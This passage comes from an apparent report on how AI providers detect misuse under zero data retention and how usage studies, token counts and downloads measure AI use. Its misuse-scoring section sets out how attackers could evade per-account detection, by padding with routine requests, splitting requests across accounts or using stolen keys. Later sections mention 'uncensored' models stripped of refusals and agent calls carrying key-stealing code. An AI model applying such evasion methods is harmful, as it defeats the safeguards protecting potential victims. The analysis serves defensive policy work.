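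The case for storing text also has a gap, because the calculation needs only one number per request. A provider could score each request, delete the text and keep a running total for the account. Anthropic already keeps something close to this, since it retains the results of its safety classifiers even under ordinary ZDR. In its September announcement, Anthropic compared storing data only with analysing each interaction and discarding it at once, and did not discuss keeping scores alone.

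Stored text is useful when several requests together reveal more than their separate scores do. Someone might ask which mail software a particular hospital uses, later how a known flaw in that software works, and then how to clear its logs. Separate scores would not show that all three questions concern the same hospital. A provider can also search stored text again after it learns of a new method of attack, which it cannot do with a running total.

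### Where the calculation fails

Real requests are rarely independent. A security consultant who asks one question about unpatched servers will probably ask several more that afternoon for the same job. Suppose an account's 30 requests come from six jobs of five requests each, and the later requests in a job add no evidence to the first. The account has then supplied six pieces of evidence, and the probability of misuse is about 0.01%. A system that treated all 30 requests as independent would calculate 66% and flag the consultant. Better software would estimate how requests depend on one another, but its developers need examples of real traffic and confirmed cases of misuse to build it.

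Dependence can also make the evidence stronger, as with the hospital. The multiplication above would then understate the danger.

Routine requests can hide an attack. If the attacker adds 60 of them, each slightly more likely to be sent by an ordinary user than by an attacker (a likelihood ratio of 0.9), the probability that the user is an attacker falls from 66% to about 0.3%.

An attacker can also spread requests over several accounts. Thirty requests over ten accounts is three per account, which gives each account a probability of roughly one in 30,000. To connect the accounts, the provider must find a link such as a shared payment card, a network address or near-identical wording. Under the June rule, Anthropic could in principle compare text from all the customers whose data it held, but under EFS each customer's records are stored separately under separate keys. The public descriptions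 mention patterns across requests but do not make clear whether the software can compare one customer's records with another's. Anthropic could notice similar alerts from several customers, but only if each customer's traffic had been suspicious enough on its own to trigger one.

The opposite error occurs when one account serves many people. If 30 customers of a contract-checking website each send one mildly suspicious request, the website's account reaches 66% even though none of them is an attacker. The website's maker can prevent this by telling the provider which user sent each request.

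### Who should investigate

The companies that objected in June had legal and security reasons as well as a general wish for privacy. Rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information and drug-safety reports, so a law firm cannot simply decide to trust Anthropic's reviewers, however few there are. Stored text can also be stolen or demanded by a court. Neither EFS nor Private Safety Processing removes that risk, since a customer that used to keep nothing may now have a 30-day archive in its own cloud. If Exame is right that customers cannot open their EFS records, an intruder in their systems would have the same difficulty, which is some protection.

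The customer is also sometimes the best investigator. Anthropic has seen attackers use credentials stolen from business customers, and individual requests made with a stolen key look ordinary. A bank's security team can find out within an hour whether its own staff were testing a server on a given night, while an Anthropic reviewer would have to guess from the text.

This works less well for a small company with no security team, because nobody there would read the alerts. It fails when the customer is the attacker. A fraudster who sets up a company and qualifies for EFS would receive the Safety Case about his own activity, including a list of the incriminating transcripts. Anthropic would have an alert and could presumably restrict the account, but its staff could not read the evidence. Eligibility checks reduce this risk but don't remove it, because criminals can take over an approved company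 or work on the team that handles its alerts.

The provider also loses a way to learn from its mistakes. Anthropic has acknowledged that human review of flags helps confirm real misuse and clear false positives. Under EFS, Anthropic depends on customers to report back, and Exame reports that it does not train its classifiers on the stored data. A customer embarrassed by a real attack has some reason to keep its report short.

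OpenAI's design has the same weakness, and the consequences are more serious because OpenAI may act against an account based only on a category and a severity score. It could wait for the customer's explanation first, but a real attacker would then stay connected for longer. OpenAI has not published how it would decide whether to wait.

### What outside researchers gain

The published terms appear to give outside researchers no access to this data. Both companies give access only to the customer, the provider's software and, for a limited signal, the provider's staff. Abdullahi reports that EFS data is used only for automated safety monitoring, which would also prevent Anthropic's own researchers from using it to study what businesses do with Claude.

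With EFS, a record survives for 30 days even if the customer keeps no log. But a researcher who persuaded a bank to share that record might receive files that the bank cannot open.

The alerts would be easier to share because Safety Cases contain no prompts or responses. A bank could in principle hand over a year's worth without disclosing a client's affairs. Dividing the number of alerts by the number of requests scanned would give a rate of flagged activity for a kind of use that no published study covers, though it would leave out anything the software missed. Anthropic receives metadata from every customer in the scheme and could publish the totals, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI committed to doing so when announcing these systems.

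## Usage studies by AI companies and gateways, and the traffic they cover

Researchers outside the industry rarely see real traffic, so most published figures on what people do with AI models come from companies that run the models or pass requests to them. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, covers both a chat app and an API. OpenAI's nearest equivalent, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, covers the chat app but not API requests.

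Two other studies use gateway data. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyses the metadata of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, and focuses on November 2024 to November 2025. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of requests from the last three months of 2025 on AI Ping, a Chinese service that sends requests to vendors of open-weight models.

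Each company was reporting on its own customers. Several of Li's colleagues work for the firm behind AI Ping, and they declare this as a possible conflict of interest. OpenRouter staff wrote their study with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The figures may still be right, but outsiders cannot check them against the raw records.

### How software sorts conversations that nobody reads

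The companies use software to read conversations because no team could read a million of them, and customers would object if one tried. For the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) gives Claude an anonymised transcript and a fixed set of questions, including whether the conversation was for work, coursework or personal use, how much the user left to Claude's judgement, and whether Claude succeeded. Anthropic also matches each conversation to an entry in O*NET, a US government database of the tasks that make up each occupation.

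Suppose the clerk at the building firm asks Claude.ai whether a supplier may raise its prices. The software might label her conversation as work, match it to a task in contract administration and record that Claude produced an explanation. That would add one to each of three totals, and the analysts would learn nothing else about her.

Anthropic also groups similar requests without a fixed list, which lets unexpected uses appear. One of these groups is corporate financial analysis and valuation. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) added a classifier that sorts what Claude produced into more than 30 types. Anthropic found one of these types in 93% of chat conversations, most often an explanation (17%) or a document or report (15%). The June edition was still the latest in mid-November, as Anthropic had last updated the index on 26 June.

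OpenRouter's method is cruder. It passes about 0.25% of prompts to a Google text-classification service, which reads at most the first 1,000 characters and returns a subject, such as programming or role-playing games, with a confidence score. OpenRouter drops any label that scores below 0.5. Aubakirova and colleagues, who never saw the text, merged the rest into broad categories.

The classifier reads only the first thousand characters of a prompt, or about 250 tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming requests routinely exceed 20,000 input tokens, so the classifier reads roughly 1% of such a request. When a company's program sends the request, the opening may well be the engineers' standing instructions, and the label then describes the product rather than the user's question. The clerk's question, sent through a contract-checking website, could be labeled "legal" or "business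 software" depending on how the website's engineers worded their first paragraph.

### Why traffic under zero data retention drops out

A classifier has to read the text, but the company doesn't have to store it. OpenRouter runs its classifier while it handles the request, holds the text only in memory and keeps the resulting counts. This works only for questions decided in advance. Anthropic can answer a new question about last month's conversations only if it still has them.

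Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not keep the text after sending the answer, so it cannot sample it later. Anthropic could in principle classify this traffic as it passes, as it already does for safety. But a bank that negotiated ZDR to stop the provider from keeping its text is unlikely to want that text used for economic research. Anthropic's API figures therefore probably describe customers on default terms.

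OpenRouter's figures have a different bias. Aubakirova and colleagues call the 0.25% a random sample of all prompts, but also write that customers must opt in and get a discount for doing so. If so, the sample is random only among customers who preferred cheaper tokens to privacy, who probably include more hobbyists and fewer law firms. OpenRouter's own documentation describes a looser rule, under which it also categorises prompts from customers who have not agreed to share them. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the difference affects every category share in the study.

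### Consumer and API traffic in one company's data

Anthropic's reports give the clearest view of how much usage differs between Claude.ai and the API, because the company applies similar labels to both. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude.ai traffic as consumer use and API traffic as mostly business use. In the table, "automated" means that the user hands over a task with little or no further input.

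| Measure | Date of traffic | Claude.ai | Anthropic's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated use | August 2025 | about 50% | 77% |
| Computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding | November 2025 | 34% | 46% |
| Fixing errors in software, the commonest task on both | November 2025 | 6% | 10% |
| Ten commonest tasks combined | February 2026 | 19% | 33% |
| Extra use of Opus, then the most capable class of Claude model, for each additional $10 in the hourly wage a task commands | February 2026 | 1.5 percentage points | 2.8 percentage points |

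The 77% figure is out of date, as it comes from the edition in which Anthropic first published API data. Automated use of the API had fallen sharply by February 2026, according to the March edition. For that edition, Anthropic (2026) analysed a sample of 1 million conversations from 5 to 12 February.

Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% on the API. Many programmers had moved to Claude Code, whose requests had become a large part of the API sample. A reader who saw only the Claude.ai figure might have concluded that programmers were losing interest.

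The same shift affects estimates of economic value. The average US wage for the kinds of tasks people bring to Claude.ai fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour over three months, partly because people asked more simple factual questions and because coding had moved elsewhere. On the API, the average has risen since the index began.

API traffic also includes routine office work that consumers seldom need. In November 2025, office and administrative tasks made up 13% of API transcripts, which Anthropic reads as businesses automating their email, documents and scheduling. Sales outreach, including researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, at least doubled its share of API traffic between November and February, as did automated trading.

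In the June edition, Anthropic separated Claude Code from the API and compared it with chat and Cowork, its app for longer tasks. It rated how much people delegated to Claude on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored higher for 26 of 31 types of output, and 0.37 points higher on average across all conversations. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the work on the same task. A blog post typically took 13 rounds with Claude in chat, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had one human prompt.

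Claude Code users choose stronger models more often, but this doesn't fully explain the gap. Among conversations on the same class of model, Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. Another possibility is that Claude Code attracts people who like to delegate and would do so in any product. Comparing sessions on the same model doesn't rule this out.

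The results also depend on when the traffic was sampled. Up to March, each edition drew on about a week of traffic. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between the November and February samples, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Anthropic now samples every day, and its data from spring 2026 show personal use rising from about 35% of chat conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, the share of questions about tax was eight times that of an average day in May. A sample from that week alone would have overstated how often people usually ask Claude about tax.

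### What counts as one use

The studies also use different units. Anthropic counts conversations on Claude.ai and individual records on the API, Li and colleagues count requests, and Aubakirova and colleagues mostly count tokens.

A question and answer totaling 400 tokens count as one conversation on Claude.ai and one request on AI Ping. OpenRouter's figures are measured in tokens, so a programming request of 20,000 tokens counts as much as 50 such exchanges. Programming rose from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to over 50% by late in the year. The early figure is less reliable because consistent tagging began only in May. Part of the rise could also come from longer prompts rather than more people writing code.

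The choice of unit may explain an apparent conflict over Claude. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's traffic on OpenRouter in 2025, while Anthropic put computer and mathematical tasks at 46% of its own API records that November. The OpenRouter data also show that programming prompts are three to four times as long as general ones. If 46% of records are about coding and each is four times as long as the others, coding's share of tokens is

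(0.46 × 4) ÷ (0.46 × 4 + 0.54) = 77%

If prompts are three times as long, the result is 72%, so counting tokens instead of records could account for most of the gap. The rest may come from OpenRouter's separate "technology" category or from its customers, who are mainly developers.

Agents also make a task's share of API records a poor measure of how many people are doing it. Claude Code splits a piece of work into many smaller API calls, and Anthropic's software labels each call as a separate task. If a programmer asks for one bug fix and the agent makes 40 calls, the API data gain 40 records, while a company that sends an invoice to be summarised adds one. Counting by session would give the two equal weight.

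### The same models on two gateways

Open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen appear in both gateway studies, but their reported uses differ widely. On OpenRouter, roleplay and casual chat often accounted for more than two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens. On AI Ping, Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek's labelled traffic was mostly what they call knowledge translation and technology development. Qwen was used chiefly for programming on OpenRouter and mainly for professional services on AI Ping.

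DeepSeek use most likely differs between AI Ping and OpenRouter because the services have different customers. About 89% of AI Ping's requests came from within China, while over half of OpenRouter's use came from outside the United States and 83% of its tokens were in English. The two services also define their categories differently, and AI Ping has task labels for only part of its traffic. Li and colleagues warn against treating the labeled part as representative of the rest. People who run DeepSeek on their own computers might use it differently from either service's customers.

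To protect customers, Li and colleagues publish only traffic volumes scaled to a common reference, not absolute figures. The timing of requests still suggests how much of the traffic is automated. Requests were concentrated on weekdays and peaked between three and four in the afternoon. The number of active users rose again between nine and eleven at night, but requests did not rise in proportion. People were apparently using the models interactively in the evening, while workflows and batch jobs added much of the daytime load.

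The most useful finding for safety may be that older versions stay in use. Qwen2.5-72B still had visible traffic after newer Qwen models came out, perhaps because companies that have tested one version in their products see no reason to switch. Vendors may also compress a model, add safety filters or alter prompts without changing its name. A safety test of the newest release, run on the maker's own weights, may therefore not describe what many customers are using.

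### Which routes the studies cover

OpenRouter gives only a partial view of language model use, as Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section, though they also call it "a representative lens". They list enterprise use, locally hosted models and closed internal systems as outside their data. A company with a direct contract with OpenAI has little need of a gateway, and someone running a model on a laptop doesn't use one.

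This affects at least one of their headline trends, the fall during the year in OpenRouter share for small open-weight models, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Small models are also the ones people most often run themselves, and Aubakirova and colleagues accept that total use of them may have grown.

Anthropic has given outside researchers some access to its usage data, but only to the consumer part. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, Stanford's SALT Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied conversations from April and May 2026 without seeing the raw text. Each group worked with about 250,000 conversations, METR's from Claude Code and the others' from Claude.ai. All came from the Free, Pro and Max plans, and none from Team, Enterprise or API customers.

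Anthropic's study of how scientists use Claude examined 207,049 sessions on consumer plans between 2 August and 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. Of these, 33.7% of sessions on Claude and 48.1% of those on Claude Code involved analysing data. Coming up with ideas accounted for 4.2% and 2.1%, but for 8% in a separate sample from Claude Science, a product Anthropic launched in June. A chemist using an Enterprise account provided by a drug company would not appear in the main sample, though this is the kind of scientist whose use bears most on chemical and biological risk.

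The table sets each body of data against the nine routes. "Consumer-plan studies" means the pilot for outside researchers and the study of scientists.

| Route | Economic Index | Consumer-plan studies | Aubakirova and colleagues, OpenRouter | Li and colleagues, AI Ping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat app | Claude.ai | Claude.ai | No | No |
| Enterprise workspace | Unclear | No | No | No |
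| API, direct | Anthropic's only | No | No | No |
| API through a cloud company | No | No | Only if sent through the gateway | Only if sent through the gateway |
| Third party's product | If it calls Anthropic directly | No | If it uses OpenRouter | If it uses AI Ping |
| Gateway | Not shown separately | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent pipeline | Claude Code and other agents on Anthropic's API | Claude Code | Inferred from tool calls | Not shown separately |
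| Open-weight model at a vendor | No | No | Yes, through the gateway | Yes, through the gateway |
| Open-weight model on private hardware | No | No | No | No |

Anthropic's data does not include companies that reach Claude through Bedrock or Google Cloud. These may well include the larger and more heavily regulated customers, who often prefer to buy through a cloud company they already use.

### Why misuse hardly appears

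These studies show almost nothing about how often people use AI to commit fraud or break into computers, partly because of the categories they use. O*NET lists the tasks of lawful occupations, so a request for code that steals passwords would probably count as software development. OpenRouter's categories are subjects such as programming and translation. Sexual material falls under roleplay, where it makes up 15.4% of the tokens, but the broad category alone doesn't show that it is there.

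Some misuse also looks exactly like ordinary business. Anthropic's growing category of sales outreach covers finding likely customers, adding details about them and drafting unsolicited emails. Phishing gangs do the same three things, and a classifier reading a single request cannot distinguish the two unless the criminal states the purpose.

Sampling removes most of what is left. Suppose someone sends 30 related requests through OpenRouter over a month, each harmless on its own. At a sampling rate of 0.25%, the chance that none of them is sampled is 93%, and the chance that two or more are is about one in 400. Even then, nothing would link their labels to the same person.

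Rare behaviour also tends to disappear from usage studies when analysts drop small categories to protect privacy or get stable averages. If one conversation in 100,000 involved a serious attack, a sample of 1 million would contain about ten. Anthropic dropped any task with fewer than 100 observations in one of its analyses of how people work with Claude. That threshold is reasonable in a study of the labour market, but it would remove the ten attacks if they formed their own category.

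Adding a "misuse" category would not be enough to fix this, because when misuse is rare, even a small error rate can produce more false positives than real cases. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are malicious and a classifier catches every one, but also flags one innocent conversation in 1,000. It would flag about 1,100 conversations, about 1,000 of them innocent, and a published rate based on that total would be 11 times too high. Companies can correct for this by having staff read a sample of the flagged conversations.

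Anthropic can look at one person's activity as a whole. For the June edition, it used what it calls privacy-preserving methods to link survey answers from about 9,700 users to as many as 20 of each person's sessions. This let it study how delegation relates to people's expectations about pay and job security. Anthropic could in principle use the same technique to check whether people whose requests trigger safety checks also use Claude in other unusual ways.

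Anthropic publishes its findings on misuse separately from its Economic Index. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026), Anthropic's 154-page threat report of September 2026 described cases the company had disrupted since December 2025. These cases show what some people tried and how Anthropic caught them. But the Economic Index reports shares of a sample, so readers cannot combine it with individual cases to work out how common misuse is on any route.

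## Revenue, token counts, surveys and downloads as measures of unseen use

Published usage studies describe samples of traffic that particular companies hold, and they don't show how much other use there is. Outsiders can try to estimate it from companies' revenue, the token totals that executives announce, surveys of businesses, and download counts for open-weight models. Most of these figures are produced for other purposes, such as informing investors, and none of them counts use directly.

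### Revenue

API customers pay by the token, while most people who use chat apps pay a flat fee or nothing. If a provider published its revenue by product, outsiders could see roughly how much of its business lay outside the chat app. Google has not done so. It said in April 2026 that revenue from its generative AI models had risen 800% in a year, but The Decoder's *Google CEO says Pichai says people "love" AI Overviews* (2026) noted that it still gave no specific revenue figures for its AI business. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, left revenue for the Gemini app and the number of paying subscribers out of its third-quarter results, published in October.

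Even a full breakdown would be hard to convert into use, because prices differ so much between models. In OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* (2026), Peter Walker, head of insights at OpenRouter, reports that OpenRouter's average price fell from $0.77 per million tokens in January 2025 to $0.14 in late September 2026. Open-weight models accounted for about 60% of tokens but 26% of spending. On those figures, a million tokens cost about $0.06 on an open-weight model and $0.26 on a closed one, so a thousand dollars of revenue could represent anywhere from about 4 billion to 16 billion tokens.

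Some revenue also appears twice. If the clerk at the building firm uses a contract-checking website, the firm pays the website's maker and the maker pays the model's provider, so two companies earn revenue from one question. The Decoder raises a related problem with Google's cloud orders, because Google invests in start-ups such as Anthropic that then spend the money on Google's services. If the clerk runs an open-weight model on the office computer instead, no provider earns anything.

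### Token totals

Google discloses more about tokens. *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026), the text of the chief executive's speech at Google's developer conference in May, gave a total of more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all products. Google's APIs were processing about 19 billion tokens a minute, or roughly 850 trillion a month, about a quarter of the total. Much of the rest presumably went through products such as Search, where AI-written summaries had over 2.5 billion monthly users, many of whom had typed an ordinary search and never opened a chat app.

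Pichai also said that Google's internal AI tools for software developers were processing more than 3 trillion tokens a day, up from half a trillion in March. OpenRouter (2026) announced on 28 May that its gateway was handling 25 trillion tokens a week, or about 3.6 trillion a day, for more than 8 million developers. Google's internal developer tools were therefore processing almost as many tokens as all of OpenRouter, and none of the usage studies covers them.

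A few customers can account for a great deal of traffic. Pichai estimates that the top companies each process about a trillion tokens a day. If one of them negotiated zero data retention (ZDR), its provider could no longer study about 30 trillion tokens of text a month.

### One gateway against one provider

Dividing a gateway's volume by a large provider's gives some idea of how much of the market the gateway handles. The table does this for OpenRouter and Google's APIs at two dates. Pichai and OpenRouter gave the May figures. The October figures come from Alphabet's results of 28 October, as Rijo reports them, and from EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026), published on 17 November.

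| | May 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's APIs, tokens a minute | 19 billion | nearly 32 billion |
| Google's APIs, tokens in a 31-day month | 848 trillion | 1,428 trillion |
| OpenRouter, tokens in the month | 111 trillion, from 25 trillion a week | 790 trillion |
| OpenRouter's volume as a share of Google's | 13% | 55% |

In May, OpenRouter's volume was 13% of the volume of Google's APIs and about 3% of the volume across all Google's products. By October it had grown sevenfold, while Google's API traffic had grown by about two thirds. It has kept growing, and reached 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). An estimate of its size from six months ago is now far too low.

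The 55% still does not measure how much of the market OpenRouter covers, because the denominator includes only Google's volume and leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS and the Chinese companies' own APIs. The two totals may also overlap, since both companies could count a request that OpenRouter passes to a Gemini model.

Agents inflate the count too. OpenRouter attributes 76% of its October tokens to keys that it labels as agents', which it identifies from signals such as how often a key calls tools and how long it waits between requests. An agent normally sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, the first request contains 10,000 tokens, and each of the next 39 steps adds 1,000. The model receives

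10,000 + 11,000 + 12,000 + … + 49,000 = 1,180,000 tokens

Only 49,000 of those tokens are new. The other 96% are text the model has already read, which providers usually cache and charge less for. Doubling the agent's steps from 40 to 80 more than triples the total, to 3.96 million tokens. By token count, the 40-step job equals nearly 3,000 of the clerk's 400-token questions.

Real logs show similar proportions. Inc. Russia (2026) cites an Andreessen Horowitz figure that cached text made up more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a gateway in which the firm has invested. A consulting company found that re-read text made up 96% of the input to its own Claude Code agents in September.

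If 85% of the agents' tokens in October were cached, OpenRouter handled about 280 trillion new tokens that month. Google's headline figure of 1,428 trillion does not separate new tokens from cached ones. OpenRouter's volume would then be 20% of Google's if Google left out cached tokens, or 55% if Google counted them as OpenRouter does.

The ratio is probably even lower when measured in money. OpenRouter handled 164 trillion tokens in a week of late September, which cost its customers about $23 million at $0.14 per million tokens. Google Cloud took in about $1.5 billion a week in the first quarter of 2026, though much of that would have paid for storage and other services unrelated to language models.

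News reports sometimes treat OpenRouter, a single gateway, as the whole market. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026) reported that AI models "worldwide" processed 172 trillion tokens between 5 and 11 October, but that figure counted only OpenRouter's traffic. Google's APIs alone were processing about 320 trillion a week that month. The article also compared 87 trillion tokens for Chinese models with 19 trillion for American ones, but these figures don't show which country's models the world uses most. They cover only OpenRouter and leave more than a third of its total unassigned, probably because the comparison included only the highest-ranked models.

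### Business surveys

Surveys can cover firms whose usage logs researchers cannot see. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Because the answer is yes or no, a building firm where one clerk asks about a price clause counts the same as a bank whose software sends a trillion tokens a day. Respondents may also not know about staff who use personal accounts, or about a product that calls a model in the background. The survey therefore measures how widely AI has spread among firms, as far as their managers know.

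In a 2026 survey by McKinsey, a consulting firm that sells advice on adopting AI, 40% of respondents at large organisations said they were scaling agents, up 13 percentage points in a year, according to Inc. Russia. Respondents may mean different things by "scaling", from a single tool for the finance department to thousands of agents in every office.

Agent traffic on OpenRouter grew far faster over about the same year. Agent keys produced 8% of the gateway's tokens in October 2025. OpenRouter was handling about 5 trillion tokens a week, judging by its figure for the end of November, so agents accounted for perhaps 2 trillion in the month. A year later they accounted for 600 trillion, roughly 300 times as many, while McKinsey's percentage had risen by about half. The two measures cover different customers and do not contradict each other. But a survey of this kind can't measure further growth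 at a firm that has already answered yes, and such a firm can multiply its agent traffic very quickly.

A better questionnaire could close part of the gap. Firms know which providers they pay, whether they have a zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract and whether they run models on their own servers. Surveying a representative sample of firms about this and their monthly token bills would let researchers estimate use by route without reading any prompts.

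### Downloads

Self-hosted models produce no token bill, so download counts are the obvious substitute as a measure of their use. Hugging Face, the leading public repository of models, shows a count for each one. But these counts record file requests, which can come from almost anything.

Automated systems can push download counts well above the number of users. A software team may set up a test that downloads a fresh copy of the model every time someone changes the code, and a team of five could generate hundreds of downloads a week. Converted versions also inflate the count. Volunteers compress models to fit on home computers, a process called quantisation, and each compressed version has its own files. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models themselves, describes one member's model that others rebuilt in three sizes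 and shared in several compressed formats. Someone looking for a version that fits a laptop might download four and keep one. Forum members also complained that software updates broke compatibility with older model files, and anyone who then downloaded a replacement was counted again.

Downloads can also undercount use, and these errors can be much larger. A vendor can download a model's files once, copy them between its own machines and sell access to the model. Walker counts 1,342 combinations of model and vendor serving traffic on OpenRouter, up from about 330 at the start of 2026. According to Global Times, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in one October week. The vendors behind that traffic might account for a few dozen of the model's downloads. A hospital that installs a model on its own server could serve thousands of staff from one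 download, and their use would appear in no vendor's records.

These errors don't cancel out predictably. A thousand downloads could come from one team running an automated test for a few weeks, or from a thousand hospitals serving a million staff between them. The ratio between two models' downloads is a little more informative, but only if people obtain and use both in the same way. They don't when one model fits on a laptop and the other needs a data centre.

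A publisher of local software is better placed. Ollama's count of requests would leave out other programs, but it would at least measure use.

### Why people run models themselves

Lee and colleagues studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit community that discusses running and adapting open-weight models. Their study shows why some people choose to run models locally, and so how local use may differ from what the usage studies record. It does not measure how much local use there is.

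The researchers collected posts from 10 March 2023 to 30 January 2025 and removed bots, deleted items and one-word comments, which left 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments. Software grouped the posts into 56 topics, and the researchers judged 23 of them relevant. From these they took the posts with the most comments, excluding any that dealt only with closed models, operating-system problems or particular hardware. One researcher then read the material and coded it by theme, and the team met regularly to discuss the interpretation.

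The paper gives the size of the final sample as both 134 posts with 2,270 comments and 124 posts with 14,813 comments, and does not explain either difference. The 134 posts consist of 55 on openness and adoption and 79 on development, so ten posts may have been counted in both groups. The 14,813 comments match the total under the 124 posts, and the 2,270 may be the ones the researcher coded. The larger set of comments came from 5,647 people, about 9% of everyone who commented on the forum, and half of them wrote only one comment in the sample.

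Control was a recurring reason for running models locally. One member said that unannounced changes to a company's API had broken their workflow, and another had received wildly different answers to the same prompt. A local model doesn't change until its owner replaces it. Members also wanted to keep private code and personal data away from what one called "some American company that's getting rich off my data". One member used language models in therapy and ran them locally to protect patients' privacy.

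The members disagreed about cost. Someone who has already bought the hardware pays only for electricity, which makes it cheap to experiment. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, not counting the price of the machine, against $400 through the cheapest API. Another estimated that a new Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years before it cost less than using OpenAI's models. The first member's 8 billion tokens, equal to 20 million of the clerk's questions, were processed on one person's computer, which shows how much use can be missing from every count.

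Some members wanted to escape the safety filters of commercial models, which they called paternalistic. They compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". They used "uncensored" versions, which other people had modified to remove refusals, for uses including horror stories and erotic role-play. Members tended to see little risk in free modification, arguing that bad actors would exist whether or not the models were available. A provider's classifiers would flag some of this use, but the study doesn't show how common it is or how often it would harm anyone.

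Other members were put off by difficult installation, weaker performance than closed models (especially in languages other than English), and the cost of processing very long texts at home. The performance gap may matter less now than in January 2025, when the data ended. Open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter traffic in late 2025, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, and about 60% by autumn 2026. However, this traffic runs on vendors' servers, so the rise shows that customers think the models are good enough, not that more people run them at home.

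The people who post on the forum are self-selected and mostly enthusiasts, and choosing the most-discussed threads favours subjects that people argue about, such as censorship, over routine work. An accountant whose employer installed a model on the office server has no reason to join. Someone who runs a model to write phishing emails also has no reason to join, or at least none to mention that use. Some forum members sell customised models and private installations to businesses, and their customers' staff would not appear in the sample. The reasons Lee and colleagues found are real, but nobody can use them to estimate percentages of local users.

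### The figure that is missing

These measures are not enough to estimate a range for the unseen share of AI use. The closest available figure is Google's for May, when about a quarter of its tokens went through APIs. That figure can't represent the whole industry, because few other providers have a search engine that writes AI summaries for billions of people. It also doesn't show how much of that quarter came under zero data retention (ZDR) or through companies that keep no logs.

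The answer would also depend on whether use is counted in people or in tokens. Most people who use AI may well do so through chat, since a billion people a month open the Gemini app alone, but agents could account for most tokens, as they already do on OpenRouter. A study of chat logs could therefore cover most users but only a small share of the text that models process.

For use that passes through a provider, the missing figure is the number of tokens by route (chat app, enterprise workspace, API, cloud company), with tokens under zero data retention (ZDR) counted separately. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and AWS could each calculate it for their own traffic from billing and account records, without reading any content. They may have commercial reasons not to publish it, since competitors could learn where their large customers are.

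Nobody has a total count of self-hosted model use. Each owner has at most the logs of one machine, and software publishers such as Ollama have at most a count of requests for their own programs. Only a survey of a representative sample of people and firms, including those who have never visited a forum about self-hosting, could produce an estimate.

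## Studies of agents at work

Agents account for most of the tokens that pass through OpenRouter, but token counts do not show what the agents did. To find out, researchers have to follow a task through many requests and into the other systems it involved.

### Why agents are harder to observe than chats

Suppose the building firm sets up an agent to check supplier invoices against contracts every night. The firm's program sends the model an instruction and a list of tools for tasks such as opening a file or sending an email. The model replies with a command to open the first invoice. The program opens it and sends the contents back in a new request, and the cycle repeats. With a few dozen invoices, one instruction can produce several hundred requests in a night.

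In a chat, a person who gets a bad answer often objects, and the objection stays in the log as a sign that something went wrong. When an invoice agent runs while the clerk who set it up is asleep, nobody reads its answers as they arrive, so nobody objects to the bad ones.

The provider also sees only part of the work. If the model generates a request to email a supplier about a price, the provider receives the text of the email and any confirmation the firm's program returns. The provider cannot tell whether the program sent the email, held it for the clerk to approve or was running a test. If the program did send it, the supplier has the email but may not know that AI wrote it.

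Browser agents operate websites on a user's behalf, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) points out that the sites' owners may have no relationship with the agent's developer. Amazon threatened legal action over Comet, a browser agent made by the search company Perplexity, because it did not identify itself as an agent. A shop that mistakes agents for ordinary customers can't count agent visits, even though it logs every visit.

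### Anthropic's studies of API agents and Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest published study of agents across many customers. Anthropic could not reliably tell which API requests belonged to the same agent run, so it studied individual tool calls, which are requests by the model to use a tool. It sampled 998,481 calls at random from its public API and had Claude rate each one for risk and for independence from human direction.

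Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Actions that appeared irreversible made up 0.8% of the sample, or about 8,000 calls.

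The riskiest group of calls involved hidden code for stealing API keys. Anthropic believes that many of these were security tests but could not confirm this, since a test and a real theft can look identical in a single call. It also could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place.

As in the Economic Index, counting each call separately gave extra weight to long programming jobs. Anthropic also dropped any group of actions that came from too few customers, so a lone attacker doing something unusual would not appear in the results.

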